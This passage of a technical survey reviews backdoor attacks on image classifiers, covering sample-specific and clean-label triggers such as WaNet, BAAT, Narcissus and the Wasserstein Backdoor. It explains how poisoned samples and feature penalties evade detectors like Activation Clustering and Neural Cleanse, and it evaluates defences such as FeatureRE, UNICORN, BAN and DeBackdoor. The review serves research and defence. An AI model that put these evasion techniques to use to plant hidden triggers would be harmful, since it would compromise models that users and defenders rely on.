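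The observed 30.1% is close to the remaining third. Adap-Blend, which splits its samples evenly, had a success rate of 53.9% at the same poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues also found that correctly labelled samples reduce success. When they held the payload at 150 samples and raised the number of correctly labelled samples from 0 to 450, Adap-Blend's success rate fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. With 450, the payload was only a quarter of the triggered samples, so the success rate did not simply match the payload's share. The number of samples would have to matter too, as conjectured.

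The other datasets fit this pattern less well. At a 5% poisoning rate, Adap-Blend succeeded on more than 90% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Adap-Patch succeeded on at most 3% at a 0.3% rate and did better at 5% on all three datasets. On Imagenette, which has fewer than 10,000 training pictures, 0.3% may be too few samples. Dataset size cannot explain the result on CIFAR-100, which is as large as CIFAR-10. Its larger number of classes may be the reason, since Qi and colleagues attributed Adap-Patch's weak result on GTSRB to the number of classes.

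An attacker who controls only the data must choose the number of payload samples without being able to check it on the victim's network. Qi and colleagues found that their attacks became noticeably easier to detect with 1,000 payload samples, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger despite the correctly labelled pictures. The right number is small but not too small, and it differs between datasets.

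### Matching the spread of clean features

With control of training, the attacker can measure the features and adjust them. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) calls such attacks latent-space backdoors. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, built the Wasserstein Backdoor by adding one term to LIRA. As in LIRA, a generator adds faint noise to each picture, here with a limit of 0.01 per pixel, and the classifier's loss is unchanged. The generator now minimises

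loss(f(T(x)), t) + R(clean features, triggered features).

The first term is the same as in LIRA. The second, R, uses a version of the Wasserstein distance to measure how much the distributions of clean and triggered features differ.

You can compute this distance for plain numbers by sorting both sets, pairing them in order and taking the square root of the average squared gap. If three clean pictures have the values 1, 3 and 5 and three triggered ones have 7, 2 and 3, the sorted gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and the distance is about 1.3. If the triggered values were 11, 13 and 15, it would be 10. Because the values are sorted first, the two sets only need to be similar overall, and a triggered picture does not have to match its own clean version.

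Features are long lists of numbers, 512 of them in Doan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so the method first projects them onto single directions. The usual approach, the sliced Wasserstein distance, averages over random directions and often needs thousands. Doan and colleagues instead use the directions that the output layer uses to score the classes, one for each class:

R = √((1/C) · Σ (distance in direction c)²),

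where C is the number of classes and the sum runs over them. This is cheaper and concentrates on directions that matter for classification. However, ten directions cannot capture every difference between features with 512 dimensions. Two groups that differ only at right angles to all ten have a distance of zero, so a detector that looks elsewhere might still separate them.

The choice of clean pictures also matters, because the output layer scores a picture using exactly these directions. The printed formula uses clean pictures of all classes. If the triggered features matched the spread of all classes in every direction, few triggered pictures could score as the target class. In their reasoning, Doan and colleagues instead compare triggered pictures with clean ones from the target class, which avoids this conflict.

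The attack succeeded on about 99% of triggered pictures on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, with clean accuracy within one percentage point of LIRA's. Without R, the attack is essentially LIRA, and the triggered and clean features formed clearly separate groups on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Making the trigger depend on the picture therefore did not hide it in the features.

To test Activation Clustering, Doan and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well its two clusters matched the true division into clean and triggered pictures. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. They compared their attack with BadNets and with Adversarial Embedding, an earlier attack that also penalises differences in the features.

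| Network and dataset | BadNets | Adversarial Embedding (ASR) | Wasserstein Backdoor (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 (76.4%) | 0.038 (99.8%) |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 (91.4%) | 0.014 (99.7%) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.001 (96.2%) | 0.000 (99.9%) |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 (74.3%) | 0.101 (99.9%) |

In the Spectral Signatures test, the outlier scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered pictures overlapped. These are good results against two early detectors, but the comparison does not include SCAn or SPECTRE, which in Qi and colleagues' tests found samples that the early detectors missed.

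### Two other targets for the penalty

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DEFEAT*, put the penalty on the classifier instead of the generator. Their trigger is a single noise pattern added to every picture, so it is not sample-specific, although they call it adaptive because they readjust it as the classifier changes. The pattern minimises the loss for the target class plus a penalty when the change to the picture exceeds a set budget. The classifier minimises

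loss on clean pairs + 0.1 × (loss on triggered pairs + hidden-feature penalty).

To compute the penalty, Zhao and colleagues first train a small auxiliary classifier for each chosen hidden layer to predict the class from that layer's features. They use clean pictures for this training and leave the main network unchanged. During the attack, the penalty is the average difference between the auxiliary classifiers' outputs for a picture and for its triggered version. The auxiliary classifiers should therefore still label a triggered picture of a cat as a cat, even though the main network labels it as an aeroplane.

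With 10% of the training set poisoned, attack success ranged from 98.8% to nearly 100% across three datasets and three networks. Zhao and colleagues tested four defences, but none of them clusters features. This gap matters because Activation Clustering searches for pictures in the target class that resemble another class. The penalty is meant to reduce the trigger's effect on hidden features, not to make triggered pictures resemble the target class. Keeping a triggered cat close to other cats could therefore make it stand out more in a target class of aeroplanes.

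Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, aim directly at the target class. Their generator gives each pixel a probability of going up or down by one brightness level, and the attack draws the actual changes at random. The total loss is

classification loss + 0.3 × entanglement loss + β × number of changed pixels.

The classification loss covers both clean and triggered pictures. The entanglement loss is the squared distance between a triggered picture's features and the average features of clean pictures in the target class. Minimizing it pulls the triggered picture's features into that class's group. The last term keeps the trigger sparse, and its weight β starts at 0.1 and doubles every 20 epochs.

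The attack success rate was 99.87% on GTSRB and 99.96% on CelebA, and benign accuracy was about half a percentage point below that of ordinary training. The trigger changed roughly 0.7% of pixel values on GTSRB and 2.2% on CelebA. But matching only the average of a class's features hides triggered inputs less well than matching their spread. If the entanglement loss reached zero, every triggered picture would have identical features at the centre of the class. A search for outliers would miss these pictures, but a search for an unusually tight group might find them.

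| | Wasserstein Backdoor | DEFEAT | Feature entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Noise made for each picture | One noise pattern for all pictures | One-level changes made for each picture |
| What triggered features should resemble | The spread of clean features | The same picture without the trigger | The average of the target class |
| What the penalty trains | The generator | The classifier | Both |

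### Looking at earlier layers

Most feature-based detectors examine only the last layer before the classification layers, so an attack can evade them if its triggered inputs blend in with clean ones there. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared clean and triggered pictures at every layer. In the second half of the network, clean pictures of the target class begin to resemble one another before the trigger takes effect, and triggered pictures come to resemble them later. The difference is therefore largest at some intermediate layer and may disappear by the layer these detectors examine, as it did for BadNets on GTSRB.

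The defence finds this layer without knowing the trigger. For each class, the defender averages the features of a few clean pictures at every layer in the second half of the network, then finds the layer where clean pictures move most towards their class average from the layer before. For a new input, the defender adds up its similarity to the average at that layer and the two before it, and flags the input as suspicious if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the usual value.

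Across six attacks, including WaNet, ISSBA and Input-Aware, the method detected 98.1% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On GTSRB, it detected all triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones, while Activation Clustering detected an average of 24.7% of triggered inputs. SCAn detected only 0.09% of Input-Aware samples.

Jebreel and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains the network to reduce the difference at every layer. Detection fell slightly and the attack still worked, but clean accuracy dropped so far that they expected a user to reject the model. This is encouraging, but they tested only one way of adapting, and not Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend or any of the three penalties above. The Wasserstein Backdoor constrains only the last layer in its main experiments, so it may well be detectable in earlier layers. DEFEAT constrains several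 layers, but it does so by keeping triggered pictures close to their original class, which preserves the difference this defence measures.

### Using the correctly labelled samples against the attack

Guo and colleagues designed LFPD, the Local-Feature-Powered Defense, for TaCT and the two Adap attacks. These attacks disguise their payload with correctly labelled samples that also carry the trigger, so the defence uses those samples to separate the payload from the target class.

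The defender trains a network on the suspect data with an extra loss term that pulls the features of two pictures together if the pictures share small details. The method finds ten corners in each picture, which are points where brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and counts how many of their surroundings match. The term applies only to pairs that match better than any two clean pictures from the same two classes, as pictures with the same trigger tend to do. The features of a payload sample labelled "aeroplane" then move towards those of triggered cats and ships, and away from those of genuine aeroplanes. The defender flags samples that fit poorly with the clean pictures of their class and trains the network to forget them.

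On CIFAR-10, LFPD detected essentially all the payload samples of all three attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean ones. Four of the five other defences tested, including the Beatrix detector, did about as well as chance. LFPD reduced attack success from 86.4% to 0.1% for TaCT, from 84.4% to 4.8% for Adap-Blend and from 66.1% to 6.3% for Adap-Patch. Benign accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

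These detection rates are a best case, because Guo and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise the gap between correct and false alarms, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. They used one dataset and one network, and did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. LFPD can expose the samples that Adap-Patch disguises, but it needs poisoned pictures to share visible details. An attacker who knows this could use a warp or a trigger made for each picture, which may leave no matching corners.

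## Do these triggers work when the labels must stay correct?

ISSBA, TaCT and the two Adap attacks give some pictures a false label, which an inspector can notice without knowing what the trigger looks like. Clean-label attacks avoid this, but most sample-specific triggers stop working when the labels must stay correct.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested WaNet and ISSBA in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. They used 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training pictures each, and altered 400 pictures in the target class without changing any labels. Guessing would give an attack success rate of 1%. WaNet's rate was 2.2% on VGG-16 and 1.0% on ResNet18, and ISSBA's was 0.9% on both.

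With the same number of altered pictures but false labels, WaNet succeeded on 76.4% and 40.8% of triggered pictures, while ISSBA succeeded on only 1.5% and 1.8%. Keeping the labels correct therefore explains WaNet's failure, but ISSBA had another problem, probably that 400 pictures (0.8% of the training set) were too few. Li and colleagues had poisoned at least 2% of the training set to get success rates above 95%.

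Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the failure: the picture's true content already explains its label, and a pattern that changes from picture to picture is hard to learn.

### The true content already explains the label

To show how strong the true content is, Zhu and colleagues added adversarial noise to every training picture. They used a robust network to make the noise, so that it would disturb the features that define each class. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy on clean test pictures fell only from 86.0% to 76.7% on VGG-16, and from 79.8% to 64.8% on ResNet18. But these networks had already learned the classes by training on the whole of ImageNet, and some of the remaining accuracy must come from that.

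*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of the labels more directly, because it compares results for fixed triggers that are easy to learn. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, BadNets succeeded 88.1% of the time with false labels and 2.6% with correct ones. Blend's success rate fell from 78.0% to 1.4%. Simply adding an arbitrary trigger to target-class pictures was ineffective unless the attacker altered an extreme share of the class, such as 70%.

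### A varying pattern is harder to learn

Zhu and colleagues tested the other reason by turning sample-specific triggers into fixed ones. They took the pixel change that ISSBA made to one picture and added it to every picture they poisoned. They repeated this with the changes from two other pictures, and did the same for WaNet. The fixed versions succeeded more often at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%.

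They also proved a related result for kernel regression, a simplified model of a neural network. Kernel regression classifies a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures. For triggers that add something to the pixels, the expected confidence in the target class is at least as high with a fixed trigger as with a sample-specific one. For example, suppose a poisoned training picture and a test picture are 10 apart before the trigger is added. Adding the same pattern to both leaves them 10 apart, but adding unrelated patterns that are 5 apart increases the distance to about √(10² + 5²) = 11.2, so the test picture resembles the poisoned one less. The proof assumes that pixel values are uniformly random and does not cover warps, so the experiment is better evidence about real networks.

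A stronger trigger can make up for this, at least for WaNet. The clean-label version succeeded 1.4% of the time on ResNet18 at the usual warping strength of 0.5, and 14.0%, 40.5% and 60.0% of the time at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2. Amplifying ISSBA's pixel changes eightfold raised its success rate only to 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues reject this approach because the stronger triggers leave visible blurring and ringing.

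### Attribute triggers

Their own attack, BAAT (backdoor attack with attribute trigger), also makes large changes, but to something that a person would accept as part of the picture. On faces, an image editor gives the target person a tall purple hairstyle. On ImageNet, a style-transfer network makes the picture look like an oil painting. The labels stay correct because the edits don't change which person or object the picture shows. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs a picture from another class through the same editor or style-transfer network.

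The attribute has to be rare in the dataset. If other people in the training set also had purple hair, the network would learn from their pictures that purple hair does not identify the target person.

Zhu and colleagues altered 80% of the pictures in the target class. This came to 320 pictures of one of 20 people from the face dataset VGGFace2, and 400 pictures in the ImageNet subset. The table gives the results in per cent. TUAP is an older clean-label attack that adds the same optimised pattern to every picture, and here it changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels.

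| Dataset and network | ASR, WaNet with correct labels | ASR, TUAP | ASR, BAAT | BA, BAAT | BA, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 14.5 | 46.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet18 | 9.9 | 55.9 | 80.6 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.2 | 16.3 | 66.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 79.8 |

The painted pictures slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet, perhaps because they added variety to the training data.

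BAAT's 59.3% on ResNet18 is about the same as the 60.0% for the strongest warp on the same data, so the comparison does not show that networks learn attributes more easily than strong warps. BAAT's advantage over WaNet there is in how the pictures look. The attribute may also be less varied than "sample-specific" suggests. The pixels change differently in every face, but the hair is always purple, so a network could learn the colour and ignore the hairstyle, as the network in the first stage of DFST learned a purple tint.

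Neural Cleanse recovered meaningless patterns from the BAAT networks, and SentiNet's heatmaps covered the outline of the object or the whole picture. STRIP's average entropy was 0.81 on faces, compared with 0.22 for BadNets. SCALE-UP, which flags inputs whose prediction stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied, scored 0.47 on faces and 0.31 on ImageNet, where 0.5 is chance. The ImageNet score is so far below chance that a defender who reversed the rule would do better than chance.

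Attempts to weaken the backdoor had mixed results. Shrinking and padding each face picture before classification cut the attack's success rate from 80.6% to 35.7%, but also lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Mode connectivity repair, which looks for a clean model on a path between two sets of weights, cut the success rate to 17.6% with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the attack still succeeded 43.1% of the time after the same repair. Zhu and colleagues call BAAT resistant "to a large extent", which is too generous given the 17.6% result.

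### Is a visible edit suspicious?

BAAT gives up the imperceptibility that WaNet and ISSBA were designed to achieve. Zhu and colleagues defend the visible edits by arguing that an inspector who sees only the edited picture, with no original to compare it with, has no reason to reject a person with purple hair. They assume that the inspector does not know what the target person looks like, and that users of a large image collection accept any picture whose content fits its label.

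This argument is reasonable for a single picture but weaker for a whole class. At the poisoning rate in the table, four out of five pictures of one person show the same unusual hairstyle, and four out of five in one ImageNet class look like oil paintings. Someone who browsed the data class by class would almost certainly notice the pattern.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers*, asked people to judge whether single pictures looked plausible. Their trigger is an ordinary object, such as a red flower beside a dog. A language model suggests objects that would suit the dataset, an image-editing model inserts the chosen one into each picture, and a captioning model checks that both the dog and the flower are there. If either is missing, the image-editing model runs again with different settings.

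Participants took 58.5% of the edited pictures for genuine and 44.0% of the genuine ones for edited, an average error of 51.3%, which is about what guessing would give. In the same study, the average error was 35.4% for WaNet and 21.4% for BppAttack, so participants found the visible edit harder to identify than faint changes to the whole picture.

With a red flower as the trigger and 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 95% of triggered pictures in a dataset of 15 dog breeds. The attack uses false labels, so this result does not show that such objects would work in a clean-label attack.

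Wang and colleagues wanted a trigger that would still work when photographed, since faint triggers often fail. They tested this on only 45 dog pictures, three per class, by printing the triggered pictures and photographing the prints with a phone. The red flower trigger worked 95% of the time, compared with 19% for ISSBA and 2% for BadNets. WaNet worked 74% of the time, but its network classified only 40% of clean pictures correctly in this test, so some of its success may come from a general bias towards the target class.

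Using natural objects as triggers also limits the attacker. A red flower looks out of place on some vehicles, and the editor could not put a collar on a car. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks*, a 2024 paper on real objects as triggers, points out another weakness, which is that unintended objects or classes can set off the backdoor. A model's owner could discover a red-flower backdoor because some customers photograph their dogs near red flowers.

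### Narcissus: one pattern that strengthens the class

Zeng and colleagues went the other way and used one faint pattern for every picture. They argue that earlier clean-label attacks failed because their triggers were arbitrary and had nothing to do with the target class. Narcissus chooses the pattern δ that minimises

the sum of loss(f(x + δ), t) over pictures x that already belong to class t,

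with no value of δ larger than 16 brightness levels. If the target class is "bird", δ makes pictures of birds look even more like birds to the network f. Adding δ to a picture of a truck should then push it towards "bird" as well.

The attacker does not have the victim's network, so f is a substitute. The attacker trains f on public images of other things and then for five epochs on the target class, so the attack needs no training images from the victim's other classes. The attacker adds δ to a few target-class images and triples the strength of δ at test time.

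The attack success rate was 97.4% on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned pictures and 85.8% on Tiny-ImageNet with 50. On PubFig, a dataset of 83 public figures, three poisoned pictures were enough for 99.9%. None of the other clean-label attacks in the comparison exceeded 6% on any of the three datasets.

A universal pattern is easier to learn for two reasons. During training, every poisoned picture pushes the network in a similar direction. Roughly, 25 identical pushes add up to 25 times one push, while 25 unrelated pushes of the same size add up to only about √25 = 5 times one. At test time, the triggered picture carries the exact pattern the network learned, so the network does not have to generalise from one trigger to another.

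Adding the same trigger to every picture is not enough for an attack to work with correct labels, since Blend does this and scored 1.4%. The trigger also does not have to resemble the target class. The one in *Checkerboard* makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, a pattern rare in natural pictures, and was designed without a network or data. With changes of at most 10 brightness levels, it succeeded 95.7% of the time using 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and 74.4% using one. A single picture has no others to reinforce it, so the exact match between training and test triggers must matter a great deal.

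### Has the gap closed?

Sample-specific triggers can now succeed with correct labels, but usually with more poisoned pictures or larger edits than the best fixed trigger needs.

*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported an attack of this kind with a 99.0% success rate before BAAT, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first effective one. The attack poisoned 5% of the ten-class Imagenette dataset, or about half of the target class. Its generator learns to hide the true content of target-class pictures, so that this content doesn't compete with the trigger, and to push all other pictures towards the target class. The generator trains against an ordinary network, so its triggers have some effect even before any poisoning. Part of the 99.0% may therefore come from adversarial noise rather than a backdoor.

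*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the triggers' success can occur without poisoning. It trains a trigger generator together with a substitute classifier. The triggers initially succeeded on 94.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures when 5% of the training set was poisoned, and on 91.3% when none of it was. Adding a loss that requires a clean network to keep classifying triggered pictures correctly changed these figures to 97.7% with poisoning and 6.6% without it, so nearly all of the remaining effect was a real backdoor.

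With only 25 poisoned pictures, COMBAT succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for Narcissus when its trigger was not strengthened at test time. COMBAT's triggers may vary little between pictures, which would reconcile this result with the finding that varying triggers are harder to learn. Its standard objective does not reward variety or penalise borrowed triggers, and without those terms Nguyen and Tran's generator produced much the same pattern for every picture.

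*Checkerboard*, from May 2026, compares these attacks at small poisoning budgets. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, with the same trigger strength in training and at test time.

| Dataset (poisoned pictures, share of target class) | BAAT | COMBAT | Narcissus | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20, 0.4%) | 35.0 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (50, 10%) | 83.3 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 96.4 |
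| CelebA (20, 0.04%) | 37.0 | 36.5 | 8.3 | 100 |
| 100 ImageNet classes (520, 40%) | 93.4 | 57.7 | 10.3 | 83.8 |

BAAT did better than the other two older attacks on all four datasets, and better than the checkerboard pattern on ImageNet. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, its success rate rose to 95.1%. But *Checkerboard* rightly treats BAAT as a separate case, because BAAT changes the pictures far more. The other three attacks had to stay within 10 brightness levels, or 16 on ImageNet. This limit and the missing boost at test time probably lowered Narcissus's success rate, since Zeng and colleagues reported 97.4% on CIFAR-10 with only five more pictures.

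BAAT's 93.4% on ImageNet is also much higher than the 59–66% that Zhu and colleagues reported after poisoning twice the share of the target class. The two experiments used different classes and training settings. In particular, Zhu and colleagues started from networks already trained to recognise the ImageNet classes, while the later comparison trained its networks from scratch. This difference fits the explanation for clean-label failure, because a network that cannot yet recognise the true content is more likely to learn the trigger.

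*CBV* (2026) applies similar methods to vision-language models, which answer in text, and uses diffusion models to plant the clean-label triggers. *X-Mark* (2026) uses such triggers as watermarks to help data owners. A generator adds a different watermark to each selected medical image without changing the labels, and the owner can later check whether a suspect model misclassifies other images with such watermarks.

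## Can defenders reconstruct a trigger that has no fixed pattern?

A company that receives a finished model has no training set to search for poisoned pictures and, before deployment, no triggered inputs to inspect. It can still attempt trigger inversion, which means searching for a change to clean pictures that would activate a suspected backdoor. Neural Cleanse looked for one mask and one pattern. With a warp or a generated trigger, the defender has to find something else that stays constant across triggered pictures.

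### FeatureRE: a constant in the features

Wang and colleagues introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. It looks for features in the network that respond to the trigger in much the same way every time. Such features must exist because a working trigger sends a picture to the target class whatever else the picture shows. When they respond this way, the other features no longer affect the classification.

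For example, a network could have four features and a trigger that always sets the fourth to 9. A triggered picture of a ship might then have the features 2, 5, 1, 9, and a triggered picture of a dog 7, 0, 3, 9. The points whose fourth value is 9 form a flat slice of the feature space, called a hyperplane. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on networks backdoored with six attacks, including WaNet and Input-Aware. They took the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the backdoor and found that their combined activation was similar for most triggered pictures.

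The defender does not know which features those are, or how the attacker changes the pictures. FeatureRE searches for both at once. Let A be the part of the classifier that computes the features, B the part that turns them into a prediction, and F a second neural network that alters pictures. For each class t, the search adjusts F and a mask m over the features to minimise

loss(B((1 − m)a + mc), t),

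where a stands for the features of a clean picture and c for the average features of the pictures that F has altered. This is the patch formula again, except that the mask now pastes a constant onto the features. In the example, m is 0, 0, 0, 1 and c has a 9 in the last place, so a clean cat with the features 4, 4, 2, 0 becomes 4, 4, 2, 9.

Three limits keep the search from finding something irrelevant. F must change each picture only slightly, the mask must cover at most 5% of the features, and the masked features must vary little across the altered pictures. The last limit allows the pixel changes to differ from picture to picture as long as the resulting masked features are similar. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the pasted features send more than 80% of clean pictures to class t.

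Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE and K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, on 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks per attack, using ten clean pictures per class. FeatureRE detected all 20 BadNets networks, 18 with a colour filter as the trigger, 18 with WaNet and 19 with Input-Aware. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. K-Arm also detected all 20 BadNets networks, but none with the colour filter, nine with WaNet and two with Input-Aware. For ISSBA, the test covered only five backdoored and five clean networks on ImageNet. FeatureRE detected four of the backdoored networks and flagged none of the clean ones. This result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate.

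Defenders can also use the recovered mask to disable the backdoor, by reversing the sign of the masked activations. Across five combinations of dataset and attack, this cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, and benign accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Those combinations covered WaNet, Input-Aware and the colour filter, but no patch attack. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the repair on CIFAR-10, where it removed WaNet and Input-Aware almost completely but left attack success rates of 99.8% for BadNets and 98.1% for BppAttack.

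### UNICORN: a patch in another representation

FeatureRE lets F be any small change. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, instead treat every trigger as a patch, but not necessarily a patch of pixels. Their trigger function is

T(x) = Q((1 − m)P(x) + mp),

where P converts the picture into some other representation and Q converts it back. For BadNets, P and Q leave the picture unchanged. If P separated each picture into brightness and tint, a purple cast would be a fixed pattern in the tint part, even though it changes the pixels of every picture differently.

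The search trains P and Q as neural networks while adjusting m and p. It minimises the loss for class t, with penalties if Q fails to undo P, if the mask covers more than 10% of the representation, or if the altered picture looks too different from the original.

A further penalty tests whether the search has found a backdoor or just some change that fools the network. It combines the suspected trigger features from one altered picture with the remaining features of a different, clean picture, and the network should still classify the result as t. On one architecture, the recovered triggers worked on an average of 94.3% of pictures with this penalty and 64.6% without it.

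The triggers UNICORN recovered had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks and nine architectures. The averages were similar for pixel-based attacks (96.4%), colour filters (96.6%), WaNet (95.6%) and BppAttack (93.9%). On a ResNet18 attacked with WaNet, UNICORN's trigger worked on 99.95% of pictures, while Neural Cleanse's worked on 61.9%.

These figures show that the search is powerful, but it might also find a working trigger in a clean network, so the detection test is more informative. Wang and colleagues called a network backdoored if the recovered trigger worked on more than 90% of pictures. Using this rule, they detected 19 of 20 networks with patch triggers, all 20 with filter triggers and 18 of 20 with WaNet triggers, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. They did not test Input-Aware or ISSBA.

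UNICORN often recovers a trigger that resembles the attacker's but doesn't match it exactly. This is enough for detection, because backdoored networks also respond to similar triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that the output of a backdoored network often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier to find by gradient search. Conversely, Xu and colleagues note that steeper output around triggered inputs leaves a smaller region of working triggers and makes inversion less effective.

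### Splitting the features first

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN repeat their search for every class. BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, avoids this by first separating ordinary features from the rest. In the account by Xu and colleagues, it looks for the mask m that minimises

loss(B(ma), y) − loss(B((1 − m)a), y),

where y is the picture's correct label. The features inside the mask should be enough to classify the picture correctly, while those outside should lead to wrong answers. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the features inside the mask stay the same and the others change as much as possible. No target class appears in either step.

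Xu and colleagues found that nothing in the first step stops the mask from covering everything. The features outside it are then all zero, so the network can only guess. With ten classes, guessing gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the value they measured when they left the mask's size free. Penalizing the mask's size raised the number of ResNet18 networks detected, out of 20, from 5 to 18 for BadNets, from 0 to 20 for Blend and from 7 to 18 for WaNet. For Input-Aware, the number was already 19 and rose to 20.

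### BAN: disturbing the weights

BAN, Xu and colleagues' own detector, perturbs the network's weights instead of reconstructing a trigger. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, within 30% on CIFAR-10, and chooses the factors that most increase the loss on clean pictures. The resulting mistakes spread over many classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored network they tend to fall in the target class, because the network already contains a shortcut to it.

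The result varied from run to run, so BAN combines the disturbance with the penalised mask. It runs clean pictures through the disturbed network, keeps only the features outside the mask and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class.

The table shows Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, summed over three architectures. Each row gives the number of networks, out of 60, that each method flagged. BTI-DBF appears in its corrected form.

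| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| None (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse missed every Input-Aware network but detected more than half of the WaNet networks, which fits the earlier signs that a warp leaves a weak trace of a fixed pattern. On BadNets, it did better than all three newer inversion methods. Xu and colleagues suggest that patches produce weaker features than WaNet or Input-Aware, and that a search designed for strong features misses these weaker ones.

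Their evidence for this is the loss from the features outside the mask, which was 0.26 for BadNets, 2.34 for WaNet and 2.25 for Input-Aware. But the last two values are close to 2.30, the loss from guessing. The mask covered at least 90% of the features in both cases, so the network may have had too little information left. BppAttack's loss of 2.80 is better evidence, because the network would do worse than guessing only if the remaining features were misleading.

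The comparison is also less fair to the older methods than it looks. Xu and colleagues report that FeatureRE's default settings did not work even for BadNets, and that UNICORN's defaults flagged every network as backdoored, including the clean ones, so they changed the settings for both methods. UNICORN still flagged a third of the clean networks, compared with one in 20 in its own paper, so its results depend heavily on the settings.

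BAN also detected all the WaNet and Input-Aware networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet and on 200 ImageNet classes. For each dataset, it was tested on ten networks per attack and ten clean networks, and it flagged none of the clean ones. Xu and colleagues did not test any of these methods on ISSBA.

### DeBackdoor: a search through known kinds of trigger

All of these methods need the network's weights. Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for a developer who can only run the model and has a few dozen clean images. The developer cannot compute gradients without the weights, so DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes small random changes, keeping those that help. Early in the search it also keeps some that do not, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

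The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger rarely changes any picture's label. For each picture, DeBackdoor therefore computes

1 / (1 + e^(−λd)),

where d is the model's score for the target class minus its highest score for any other class. The value passes 0.5 when the target class takes the lead, but it also rises with smaller improvements. The average over the clean pictures tells the search whether an alteration helped.

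The defender has to supply templates for the kinds of trigger to try, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warps. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software with a list of known threats. In one set of experiments, the patch template detected every backdoored network on all four datasets with no false alarms. For colour filters, detection ranged from 96% to 100%, with at most 4% false alarms.

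The template for WaNet is Nguyen and Tran's own recipe, so the search only has to find the numbers at the control points. This search separated backdoored from clean networks perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, the best warp scored 99.9% on average in backdoored networks and 28.8% in clean ones. A thousand steps were enough, which is very few for finding one particular setting of 32 numbers, so WaNet networks probably respond to many smooth warps besides the secret one. Nguyen and Tran's noise mode left that possibility open.

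For LIRA, DeBackdoor searched for a single faint noise pattern to add to every picture. The average score was 75.0% on CIFAR-10, 93.4% on GTSRB and 98.6% on MNIST, compared with at most 16.0% in clean networks. These results help to settle whether the network needs a trigger made for each picture, which Doan and colleagues did not test. The network does not need one if a single fixed pattern activates the backdoor on most pictures. Popovic and colleagues consider such patterns a by-product of training on varied triggers.

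The separation was also perfect for LIRA, in that every backdoored network scored above every clean one. But at the 95% cut-off that Popovic and colleagues call standard, a typical LIRA network on CIFAR-10 would pass as clean. To catch it, a defender would have to choose a lower cut-off without knowing which attack to expect.

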